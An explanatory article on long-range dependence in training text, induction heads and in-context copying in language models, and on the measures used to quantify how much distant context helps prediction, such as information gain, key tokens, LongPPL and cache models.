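# Long-range dependence in training text, induction heads and in-context copying

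## Next-token prediction, context and copying

Long-range dependence is the reliance of a word in a text on something far before it, sometimes thousands of words earlier. A surname near the end of a novel may depend on the first chapter, and a variable in a computer program may depend on the line that defined it. The text used to train large language models is full of such dependence, often in the form of plain repetition. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give the examples of "the Dursleys" in the Harry Potter books and "public static void" in Java code. Researchers have found components inside trained models that exploit such repetition by copying. Some have proposed that these components also explain how a model learns a new task from a few examples, but this is disputed.

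### Tokens and loss

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word is usually split into several. A token can include a space, so "National" with a leading space and "National" without one are different tokens.

Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The model in their example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the text does continue with "all", the model's loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of 0.44, or about 0.82 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with the natural logarithm). In general, for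 the token $x_t$ at position $t$,

$$L_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. Lower is better. A model that is certain of the right token has a loss of zero, and had the text continued with "that", the loss would have been 2.53 nats. For scale, GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and blind guessing among them costs 10.8 nats per token.

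Training lowers this number. The model predicts every token of a long stretch of text, the training program averages the losses, and an optimisation method called gradient descent adjusts the model's weights, its internal numerical settings, to reduce the average slightly. The process then repeats on more text. At each position the model receives the true preceding text, not its own earlier predictions. It predicts the early tokens of a document from very little text and the later tokens of a long document from a great deal, and the objective treats all these predictions alike. The model learns to use distant text only to the extent that doing so lowers the average loss.

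### The context and what it can settle

A model's context is the tokens before the one it is predicting, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Windows have grown from 512 tokens in some of the founding experiments on this subject to tens of thousands of words in the models Jurafsky and Martin describe. A model cannot use a dependence that reaches back further than its window.

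Here is a short story with its middle cut out:

> Ottoline Varga had kept the lighthouse at Skerrow for thirty years. [Nine hundred words follow about a storm, a wreck and the price of coal.] The harbour master climbed the last of the stairs and knocked on the door. He took off his hat and said that he had a letter for Ottoline Varga.

A model given only the words "knocked on the" would predict "door" nearly as well as one given the whole story. After "he had a letter for", the model can expect a recipient, but thousands of names would fit, and only the opening sentence supplies "Ottoline". Suppose a model assigns "Ottoline" a probability of 0.0001 with just the final two sentences and 0.5 with the whole story. Its loss on the word drops from 9.2 nats to 0.7. That drop of 8.5 nats is the information gain from long context, and for "door" it would be close to zero.

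"Varga" depends on the distant text as well, but in a simpler way. By the time the model has to predict it, "Ottoline" has just appeared for the second time. The model needs only to find the earlier "Ottoline", see what followed it, and predict the same again. It can do this without knowing who lives in the lighthouse or why anyone would write to her. This is in-context copying: predicting a token by reproducing what followed a similar token earlier in the same context. (A real tokenizer would probably split both names into pieces, which gives the model further chances to copy, since each piece of the name leads to the next.)

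### How a model carries information forward

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which only one kind of component can fetch information from earlier in the text. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that runs from hundreds of entries in small models to tens of thousands in the largest. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum of the original vector and these additions the residual stream, and describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

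A standard layer has two parts. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, layer $\ell$ updates the stream $h$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately, with no access to its neighbours. The attention part moves information between positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and from the scores into probabilities.

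The attention part consists of several attention heads working side by side. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones. The weights add up to one, and they determine where the head takes information from. The head then forms the weighted sum

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{i,j}\, v_j,$$

where $A_{i,j}$ is the weight that position $i$ places on position $j$ and $v_j$ is what the head extracts from the stream at $j$. It adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at $i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of where to look and the choice of what to bring back are separable. A head can find a position by one property and carry away another. There are many heads for this work: Pythia, a family of open models that researchers often use to study training, has 128 of them in its one-billion-parameter version, spread over 16 layers.

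Depth matters because heads in later layers can use what earlier heads wrote to the stream. Elhage and colleagues studied this in very small models without MLPs. With no layers, a model can predict only from the current token, which is enough to learn that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". With one attention layer, it can combine the current token with an earlier one. Copying "Varga" by the general rule takes more than one layer, because the model must find a token by what came before it. At the first "Varga", an early head can record that the preceding token was "Ottoline". At the second "Ottoline", a head in a later layer can then search for that record. The later head is an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least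 two attention layers.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Jurafsky and Martin define in-context learning as learning that improves performance or reduces some loss without updating the model's weights. The definition is sound, but it covers two things that researchers measure differently, and much of the disagreement about copying comes from confusing them.

One is the fall in loss as the model reads further into a text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, chose this meaning because it is general and does not depend on anyone's selection of tasks. They summarised it in a single number, the difference between the average loss on the 500th token of the context and on the 50th. By the 50th token a model has usually seen enough to know the language and the type of document, and the 500th lies near the end of a 512-token window. They call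 the two positions somewhat arbitrary and report that other choices leave their conclusions unchanged. Later work mostly reverses the subtraction so that a higher number means more improvement:

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) call this the token-loss difference in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, a plainer name than the older "ICL score". Anything in the first 499 tokens that helps the model predict the 500th can raise it, such as the topic, the author's style, or a name that recurs.

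The other meaning is few-shot learning, which became famous with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. The prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, then a new input, and the model must supply the output. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) write such a prompt as $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_N, y_N), x_q$, with $N$ example pairs and one query. Their tasks include giving the opposite of a word, the past tense of a verb and the capital of a country. The measure here is accuracy, the share of queries the model gets right.

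The term "in-context learning" may overstate what happens in some cases. Todd and colleagues also tried prompts with shuffled outputs, so that no example showed the correct relation. They used queries that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, answered correctly after ten intact examples. With shuffled examples, it still answered 39% of them correctly on average over six tasks, compared with 5.5% with no examples. Part of the benefit of examples therefore comes from showing the model what kind of answer to give, and the model draws the rest from what it learned in training.

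Olsson and colleagues knew of both meanings of in-context learning and expected them to go together on average, but one can logically occur without the other. A model that could copy flawlessly and do nothing else would have a large token-loss difference on repetitive text but couldn't name the capital of Egypt when asked. Across 12 models, Yin and Steinhardt found that the heads whose removal most reduced few-shot accuracy were mostly not induction heads. In all but the smaller models, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing those other heads did, so a result about one measure is weak evidence about the other.

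In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) favor a single broad concept. They argue that any body of sequences in which context appreciably lowers the loss on later predictions gives rise to some kind of in-context learning. Few-shot learning is a narrow case in which the useful context is a series of parallel examples. They suggest it may have roots in ordinary language processing, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. The model has to associate properties with objects and then use those associations, which loosely resembles a few-shot task. The paper makes a link between everyday prediction and few-shot learning plausible, but it offers a perspective rather than an experimental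 result, and similarities among abilities do not establish that they share a mechanism.

### Answers the prompt contains and answers it does not

Few-shot tasks differ in how much copying could help. In an extractive task, the model has to take the answer from the prompt. Şahin and colleagues give the example "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", where the rule is to repeat the first word of the list, so the answer is "pen". In an abstractive task, the model has to produce an answer that the prompt doesn't contain, such as "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt".

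The distinction seems to match a difference inside the models. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) reports tests of both kinds of task on models with MLP blocks removed. The models could still do the extractive task after a large proportion of the blocks were removed, but they did worse on the abstractive task. This is consistent with the idea that attention alone can copy a word from the prompt, but recalling "Cairo" requires knowledge stored in the MLP blocks during training.

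Copying may account for a good deal of a model's score on an abstractive task. If the task has only a few possible answers, such as labelling film reviews "positive" or "negative", the right label will usually appear among the examples, and a model can score well by repeating labels it has just seen. Şahin and colleagues therefore also test their models on prompts that exclude every example with the same answer as the query.

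### The hypothesis as a chain

The ideas that connect distant text to few-shot learning form a chain of three claims:

1. On some text, using distant context lowers the loss considerably.
2. Training on such text causes the model to build circuits that copy, where a circuit is a group of components that carry out a computation together.
3. Those circuits support in-context learning more widely, including few-shot learning.

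Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A researcher can check whether distant context lowers a given model's loss on a text by hiding the distant part and predicting again. The natural way to test whether training on text where distant context helps builds copying circuits is to change the training text and see which heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) did this in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They varied how often pairs of adjacent tokens recurred within a context and found that more recurrence produced stronger induction heads. Their result concerns repetition and leaves open whether distance has any further effect.

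Researchers disagree most about whether copying explains few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They described their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but correlational for large ones, and they measured in-context learning mainly by the fall in loss. Şahin and colleagues intervened in training to weaken copying and found that models still acquired abstractive few-shot abilities. They concluded that copying and few-shot learning are less closely linked than earlier work had supposed.

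Researchers can also study the link between the start of the chain and its end directly. Han, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, searched the training data of OPT, a Meta language model, for the passages that most improved its few-shot performance. They concluded that learning to use difficult long-range context encourages in-context learning. But in the passages they found, long context lowered the loss *less* than average, which a simple reading of the chain would not predict. Even a solid link between training text and few-shot accuracy also does not establish that copying lies between them.

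Distant context also helps predict both names in the lighthouse story, but in different ways. To predict "Ottoline", the model has to work out who the letter is for, while to predict "Varga" it only has to match and repeat earlier text. Text chosen because distant context helps predict it will normally contain many cases of both kinds. If training on such text improves a model, the improvement might come entirely from the repeated phrases, so an experimenter has to hold repetition fixed before attributing the improvement to distance.

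## Measuring how far back a prediction depends on the text

Before transformers became dominant, researchers were already removing distant text from language models' input to measure how much worse the predictions became. Most later measures refine this idea, differing in how much text they remove, which tokens they count and which model they use. Depending on those choices, the measured effect of distant text can range from almost nothing to more than a tenth of the model's total loss.

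### Truncation and shuffling

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) studied LSTM (long short-term memory) language models, which read one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary. They trained the models normally on Wall Street Journal articles and on Wikipedia. At test time, they supplied only the most recent $n$ tokens and compared the loss with the loss when the models had all the text before the target.

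The paper reports part of the result as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity came within 1% of its full-context value once the model had about 150 tokens of context on the news text and 250 on Wikipedia. The amount of context needed varied by word. For words that appeared at least 800 times in the training text, context beyond the last 50 tokens made no difference, while rarer words needed more than 200 tokens. Determiners such as "the" needed about ten.

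Truncation shows how far back the useful text lies, but not what the model takes from it. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore also kept 300 tokens of context and shuffled the far part. Shuffling the text more than 50 tokens back made no difference to the loss, but replacing it with random text did. The LSTM had roughly retained which words occurred there, but not their order. The models weren't trained on shuffled or truncated text, so some of the increase in loss may come from the unfamiliar input. The researchers therefore treat their measured losses as upper bounds, and the same caution applies to most of the later work.

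Transformers use text from further back. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021), Sun, Krishna and colleagues tested the Routing Transformer, a model with 490 million parameters and a window of 8,192 tokens, on 220,000 tokens sampled from old books. Average perplexity stopped improving at about 2,000 tokens of context, a quarter of the window. Shuffling the text further back than that even lowered perplexity slightly.

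Some tokens did benefit from the rest of the window. About a tenth of the sampled tokens had last occurred more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and perplexity on these kept falling as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. Continuous works of fiction benefited more than magazines and textbooks. In one novel, the model had to predict the numeral in "Chapter V", 2,300 tokens after the heading "Chapter IV". Changing the earlier heading to "Chapter V" raised the loss on the correct numeral by more than 10 nats. Averaged over 10,000 tokens, a 10-nat increase on one token adds a thousandth of a nat per token.

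A theorem by Sharan and colleagues, cited in *Lost in the Middle* (2023), gives a reason to expect small averages when the past and future of a sequence share only a bounded amount of information. If two ideal readers predict the text of a long book and one of them starts at page 200, the reader who has seen the first 199 pages predicts the rest better. But that reader's total advantage is finite under the theorem's assumption, so the advantage per token must shrink towards zero as both read on.

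Real English may not satisfy the assumption. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran four models over long web pages and averaged the loss at each position. The loss was still falling at around 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, with no sign of a plateau, although on poetry it did seem to level off. As the context grew, an increasing share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable. These tokens accounted for about half of the fall in average uncertainty, and a slow shift among the other tokens accounted for the rest.

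A curve of this kind compares a document's early tokens with different, later tokens, which might be easier to predict for reasons other than having more text before them. The token-loss difference has the same weakness, but truncation avoids it. A falling curve also doesn't prove that particular words depend on particular distant words. The model might only be refining its estimate of something constant across the document, such as its topic. Scheibner and colleagues consider this alternative and reply that it would require words to be very predictable once the topic was known, at less than half a bit (about a third of a nat) per character.

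### LAMBADA

Averages over all tokens mix the few that depend on earlier text with the many that don't. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, separated them by hand. The task in their test is to guess the last word of a short passage, about 75 tokens on average, from an unpublished novel.

They first discarded every passage whose last word was fairly easy for any of four simple language models to predict, using a probability cut-off of 0.00175. Then one person tried to guess the word from the whole passage. If the guess was right, a second person tried. If that guess was also right, up to ten others saw only the final sentence and had three guesses each, and they kept the passage only if all of these people failed. About one passage in 25 got through, which left 10,022.

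In one passage from the LAMBADA dataset, the narrator sits under a tree and eats a breakfast of toast, fruit and cold water. The last sentence begins "It almost made up for the lack of", and the missing word is "coffee". None of the models that Paperno and colleagues tested exceeded 1% accuracy on the full dataset.

The tests with human readers are good evidence that the wider passage determines the missing word, because they don't rely on any model. They don't show how common such words are, because the passages were selected so strictly. A reach of 75 tokens is also short by current standards. More than 80% of the passages contain the missing word earlier in the text, so a model could score well partly by copying.

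### Information gain

Information gain, the drop in loss calculated earlier for "Ottoline", works on any token of ordinary text and needs no human judges. For a long context of $l$ tokens and a short one of $s$ tokens, it is

$$IG(l,s) = -\ln p(x_t \mid \text{last } s \text{ tokens}) + \ln p(x_t \mid \text{last } l \text{ tokens}) = \ln \frac{p_{\text{long}}}{p_{\text{short}}}.$$

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.05 with the short context and 0.20 with the long one, the loss falls from 3.00 nats to 1.61. The gain is 1.39 nats, the natural logarithm of 4. The gain depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a rise from 0.0005 to 0.002 also yields 1.39 nats, although the token remains very unlikely. The gain can't exceed the loss with the short context, so a token that already had a probability of 0.5 can gain at most 0.69 nats.

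The gain can be negative. If the probability of the correct token drops from 0.60 to 0.40 when the model receives more text, the gain is −0.41. Even an ideal predictor would sometimes have a negative gain on a single token, because true information can make a wrong word seem more likely. Its average gain over all text could never be negative, since it could always ignore whatever didn't help, but this isn't guaranteed for real models.

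A transformer makes a prediction at every position in a single pass over a passage, but each prediction draws on everything since the start of the passage. Giving every token exactly 128 tokens of context would require a separate pass for nearly every token, which takes a lot of compute. Han and colleagues avoided this by cutting the text into blocks and limiting each token's context to the earlier tokens in its block. In a block of 256 tokens, the first token has no context and the last has 255, so the average is about 128. They scored their 2,048-token passages once in blocks of 256 to get the short-context loss, and again in blocks of 512, 1,024 or 2,048 to get the long-context loss.

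The shortcut makes the measure less accurate in two ways. A token at the start of a short block loses its immediate neighbours along with the distant text, so some of its apparent gain comes from the previous few words. And when a long block and a short block begin at the same place, each token in the short block has the same context in both, so its gain is zero by construction. This affects half of all tokens when the long blocks have 512 tokens and one in eight when they have 2,048. The value for a single token is therefore much less reliable than the average over a set of documents, which can still be compared with the average for another set scored with the same blocks, as Han and colleagues did.

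Overlapping windows give a cleaner measurement than non-overlapping ones. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) moves the short window forward 1,024 tokens at a time, and every scored token keeps between 4,096 and 5,119 of the tokens before it. Any gain from a longer window therefore has to come from text at least 4,096 tokens back.

### Key tokens and the trouble with average perplexity

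Developers have often cited low perplexity on long documents to support claims of a long context window. *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is poor evidence. One example uses LongEval, a test in which the prompt lists many lines, each pairing a label such as "tender-clause" with a number, and then asks for one of the numbers. The standard answer repeats the wording of the question and ends with the number. A model can predict nearly all of that answer from the question alone, and only the number requires the distant line. Across prompts of different lengths, perplexity on the number closely tracked the model's accuracy, while perplexity on the other words of the answer had almost no relation to it.

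Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues needed a rule for finding the tokens that play the same role. They call a token a key token if it meets two conditions:

$$\ln p_{\text{long}} - \ln p_{\text{short}} > 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \ln p_{\text{long}} > -2.$$

Under the first condition, the information gain must exceed 2 nats, so the long context must multiply the token's probability by more than 7.4. Under the second, the token must end with a probability above 0.135. The short context is 4,096 tokens in their main experiments. Some invented cases show how the conditions combine:

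| Probability, short context | Probability, long context | Gain (nats) | Key token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 8.52 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.39 | No, the gain is too small |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 4.61 | No, the token is still unlikely |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | No, the short context was enough |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.41 | No, the long context did harm |

On LongEval, where the correct classification is known, the gain alone separated answer tokens from the rest with 85.6% accuracy, and adding the second condition raised this to 98.2%. However, the second condition also excludes tokens that depend heavily on distant text but remain hard to predict, as the third row of the table shows.

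Fang and colleagues then defined LongPPL, the tested model's perplexity on only the key tokens, which a strong model selects. They computed it for nine models on 50 long US government reports from the GovReport collection and compared the results with scores on three benchmarks of long-context ability. The correlations were −0.96, −0.86 and −0.84 (negative because lower perplexity is better). Ordinary perplexity on the same reports had no useful correlation with any of the three. The difference between the two measures is large, though nine models is a small sample.

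Key tokens are rare. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), they made up 1.42% of the tokens in 10,000 GovReport sequences, nearly all of them 32,768 tokens long. If a model failed to use distant text and its loss rose by 3 nats on each of these tokens, its average loss would rise by 0.043 nats and its perplexity by about 4%. A small improvement in spelling and grammar could offset that increase, so the average alone would not reveal the failure. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* likewise concludes that perplexity may capture only how well a model handles local information.

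*Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) cites another explanation from Chen and colleagues, who suspect that the problem is less with perplexity than with data that has too little long-range dependence. The two explanations are compatible, because an unweighted average over tokens would reflect long-range dependence if dependent tokens were common.

The rarity of key tokens also makes the measure noisy. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips documents with fewer than ten key tokens because their LongPPL values were sometimes extremely high. In the 10,000 sequences just mentioned, the number of key tokens ranged from 6 to 7,127 per sequence. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Long Documents Matter?*, use the density of key tokens to choose training documents.

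### Minimal context length

Another way to approach the problem is to ask how little context is enough. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, define the minimal context length of a token as the smallest number of preceding tokens from which a model predicts it correctly and confidently:

$$\mathrm{MCL}(x_t) = \min\{\, l : x_t \text{ is the top prediction from the last } l \text{ tokens, and } p_{(1)} - p_{(2)} \ge 0.2 \,\}.$$

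Here $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. The researchers began with the last 32 tokens and extended the context in steps of 16, or 64 for longer documents, until both conditions were met. They hid the remaining text by blocking attention to it, so that every token kept its original position number.

They used three models of seven to eight billion parameters (LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B) and six datasets. Three datasets contain shorter documents, namely Reddit stories, news articles and Wikipedia pages. The other three contain government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, chosen because people expect long-range dependence in them. They took 10,000 sequences with their next tokens from each dataset. On the long documents, with between 1,000 and 7,000 tokens of context available, 75–80% of the sequences needed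 at most the last 96 tokens. The number of sequences fell steeply, roughly as a power law, as the required length grew, though less steeply for long documents than for short ones.

Vakilian and colleagues calculated these percentages using only tokens that the model predicts correctly and confidently when it has the full context. This is reasonable, because if a model gets a token wrong even with the full context, its failure with less text is little evidence of how much context the language requires. But the filter also removes many of the tokens for which distant context could matter. Suppose distant text in the story of Ottoline Varga raises the probability of her first name from 0.0001 to 0.1, while another name has a probability of 0.3. The filter would exclude this token, even though the distant text made the correct name a thousand times more likely.

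The definition also ignores any improvement from text beyond the minimal length. A token can satisfy it with a probability of 0.50 given the last 32 tokens, then reach 0.98 given the full document, a gain of 0.67 nats. Since the required margin of 0.2 guarantees the right token a probability of at least 0.2, more distant text can still reduce the loss by up to 1.61 nats. The result therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title, namely that for most tokens a model can predict well, nearby text is enough to make the right token clearly the most probable.

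Vakilian and colleagues themselves offer a variant that loosens the dependence on a single correct token. It compares the whole distribution of predictions from a short context, $p_l$, with the distribution from the full context, $p$, and looks for the smallest $l$ at which the two are close. Their measure of closeness is the Jensen-Shannon distance,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_l, p) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_l \,\|\, q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}, \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_l + p),$$

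where $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is the average extra loss from predicting with $q$ when the tokens really follow $p$. The distance is zero when the two distributions are identical.

With a tolerance of 0.2, short contexts were still the most common, though less strongly than before. With a stricter tolerance of 0.1, the distribution became much flatter and in places U-shaped, with one group of tokens needing only a short context and another needing nearly the whole text. The U-shape came mainly from the shorter sequences. Distant text thus often changes the probabilities of plausible continuations even when the most likely token stays the same. This variant doesn't use the actual next token, so it can't measure whether those changes improve the prediction.

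### How a minority of tokens carries a large average

Despite the finding about 96 tokens, limiting a model to nearby text can raise its loss substantially. Kim (2026) measured this in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, using small models with a window of 4,096 tokens. In four of the models, one component stores context and another predicts from it. Limiting the predicting component to the nearest 64 positions raised the loss by 0.32–0.40 nats per token. Applying the same limit to every layer of an ordinary 12-layer transformer raised its loss by 0.36 nats. This was about an eighth of its original loss of 2.87 nats, and it raised perplexity by more than 40%.

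The two results are compatible. A result about most tokens hardly limits the average loss, because the loss on the remaining tokens can rise a great deal. Suppose removing distant text leaves the loss unchanged on 80 of every 100 tokens and raises it by 1.8 nats on each of the other 20, cutting their probabilities to about a sixth of what they were. The average loss then rises by 0.36 nats. If the loss instead rises by 0.1 nats on each of the 80, which would rarely change the model's top prediction, a rise of only 1.4 nats on each of the other 20 gives the same average.

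Small effects seem to be widespread. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) tested three long-context models by repeatedly doubling the context, starting from 2,000 tokens. In almost every setting, more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict, and they always outnumbered the tokens that became harder. These counts include changes too slight to matter individually. Together with the 1.42% of key tokens in GovReport, they suggest that more context makes most tokens slightly easier or harder to predict and a small number much easier.

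Kim's figure may be too high, because the limit applied only at test time, to models that had learned to read much further, and part of the effect may come from the disruption itself. A model trained from the start with a 64-token limit would probably do better. The figure could also be too low, because each layer of the ordinary transformer can pass information along by up to 63 positions, so over 12 layers something said 700 tokens earlier can still reach the prediction. The experiment shows how heavily these models rely on direct access to text more than 64 tokens back, which is related to, but different from, how much useful information that text contains.

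Studies also differ in how far back text must be to count as distant. Sun and colleagues found little average benefit from text beyond 2,000 tokens, and Kim found a large one beyond 64. These findings can both be right if most of the useful text lies between 64 and 2,000 tokens back.

### What a low gain can mean

When a token has a high information gain, distant text held something useful and the model used it, but a low gain is harder to interpret.

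The token might not depend on distant text, as with "door" in the lighthouse story. Or the distant text might be informative, but something nearby gives the same information. Sun and colleagues deleted distant occurrences of words that the model was about to predict. The deletion made no difference when the word had also appeared within the last 2,000 tokens.

In other cases the dependence is real but the model can't use it. Sun and colleagues showed this clearly by pasting a copy of the exact sequence the model was about to predict into the earlier text. Perplexity was very low when the copy was within the last 512 tokens, but a copy more than 2,000 tokens back didn't help, even though the model's context contained the answer word for word. Similarly, human readers in LAMBADA used the earlier sentences to find words that the models of 2016 almost never found.

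Distant text can also contain distractors, passages that draw probability towards the wrong token. If the lighthouse story had mentioned three other people who were expecting letters, the full text would help less in predicting "Ottoline" and might even make the prediction worse. In the GovReport sequences, 25.2% of tokens were easy with the full context but had a lower loss when the model saw only the last 4,096 tokens. Sun and colleagues found a similar effect for infrequent tokens, whose perplexity fell from about 1,200 to 1,180 as the context grew from 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, then rose back to 1,200 with longer contexts.

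The low gain in the documents Han and colleagues picked out has two possible explanations. They suggest that these documents contain confounding spans, so the model has to work out which part of the distant text is relevant. They also concede that distant text can be irrelevant by nature, and so "challenging in a useless way". Their measure gives a low value in either case. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher could score the same text with a stronger model, which might detect a dependence the weaker one missed, or delete the suspected distractors and see whether the gain rises.

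### The model as a ruler

All these measures except LAMBADA's rely on a model, and the results depend on which model is used. The LSTMs of 2018 stopped benefiting from more context at about 200 tokens and the Routing Transformer at about 2,000, while the models that Scheibner and colleagues tested were still improving at that distance. The three studies used different texts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the difference is surely due to the models.

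The measured dependence also changes as a single model trains. Scheibner and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and tracked its loss at each context length. The loss at short lengths came close to its final value early in training, while the loss at long lengths improved much more slowly. Scoring a document with an early version of that model would therefore show less dependence on distant text than scoring it with the finished model.

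Fang and colleagues insist on a capable model for selecting key tokens, because a weak model gains little from distant text and so tends to miss the tokens that would reveal its weakness. When each model selected its own key tokens, LongPPL no longer distinguished good long-context models from poor ones. The selecting model does not have to be very large, though, since Llama-3.1-8B gave correlations with the benchmarks about as strong as those from a model nine times its size. Han and colleagues likewise scored their documents with a separate model of 1.3 billion parameters, and one of 350 million showed a similar trend.

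The result also depends on whether the scoring model was trained on the text. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, trained predictors on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and varied the context length. Longer contexts lowered the loss on new stories, but typically lowered it more on the training stories. A model's gain from longer contexts on its own training text may therefore come partly from memorised detail that would not help it predict a new document of the same kind.

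## How much distant context helps because text repeats itself

A rule that repeats earlier text, without using any knowledge of language, can capture part of the information gain from long context. The size of that part matters because only the remainder can require more than copying. It has been easier to bound than to measure, and it varies widely with the kind of text.

### Bursty words

Words are bursty, meaning that a word that has occurred once in a document is much more likely to occur there again than its overall frequency suggests. Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured this by cutting Associated Press news stories in half. In the 1990 stories, the word "hostages" appeared in the second half of 56% of the 1,143 stories that had it in the first half, but in only 0.7% of the 77,344 that didn't.

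The paper's subtitle refers to Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama whom American forces overthrew in 1989. The chance $p$ that a story mentioned Noriega was about 0.006. If mentions were independent, the chance that a story mentioned him twice would be $p^2$, or 0.000036. Church estimated the actual chance at about $0.75p$, or 0.0045, which is 125 times higher and much closer to $p/2$ than to $p^2$.

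A word's tendency to repeat depends little on how common the word is. "Kennedy" and "except" appeared in similar shares of the 1990 stories, but when a word appeared in the first half of a story, the chance that it would appear again in the second half was 27% for "Kennedy" and only 5% for "except". Distinctive surnames repeated much more than first names such as "John".

These are probabilities that a word appears somewhere in half a document. A language model has to predict the token at each position, and knowing that "hostages" will probably return doesn't show where in the next few hundred words it will appear.

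### Cache and pointer models

Speech-recognition researchers were exploiting burstiness by the late 1980s. They added a cache to the language model, a store of recent words with its own probabilities, and mixed the two:

$$p(w) = (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}(w) + \lambda\, p_{\text{cache}}(w).$$

The cache weight $\lambda$ sets how much the prediction relies on copying. Suppose the lighthouse story is a full novel, the right next word is "Varga", and the model alone gives it a probability of 0.001. If "Varga" makes up 1% of the recent text, a cache that only counts words gives it a probability of 0.01. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the mixture gives it $0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0019$, which lowers the loss on this word by 0.64 nats.

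A better cache would use the preceding word. If that word is "Ottoline", and "Varga" followed it four of the five times it appeared earlier, this cache gives "Varga" a probability of 0.8. The mixture's probability for "Varga" rises to 0.081, and the loss on it falls by 4.4 nats. Most of the benefit of copying here comes from using the preceding word to determine when to copy.

Copying also makes predictions worse when the right word is not in the cache. The mixture then takes away a tenth of that word's probability, which adds 0.105 nats to the loss. A gain of 4.4 nats offsets about 40 such misses, and a gain of 0.64 nats offsets only six.

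Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, replaced the match on the preceding word with something more flexible. For each earlier position $i$, their neural cache stores the network's internal state $h_i$ together with the word that came next. It then compares the current state $h_t$ with all the stored ones:

$$p_{\text{cache}}(w) \propto \sum_{i<t} \mathbb{1}[x_{i+1} = w]\, \exp(\theta\, h_t^\top h_i).$$

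A word gets a high probability if it followed earlier states similar to the current one. With $\theta = 0$ all positions count equally, and the formula reduces to counting words. The cache needs no training, so it can be added to a finished model.

They tested it on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. An LSTM alone had a perplexity of 48.7. Adding a cache of the last 100 words lowered this to 44.8, and a cache of 2,000 words lowered it to 40.8. The first 100 words of cache reduced the loss by 0.08 nats per word and the next 1,900 by another 0.09, so about half of the cache's benefit came from more than 100 words back. *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary* (Grave, Cisse and Joulin, 2017) later extended the cache to millions of positions.

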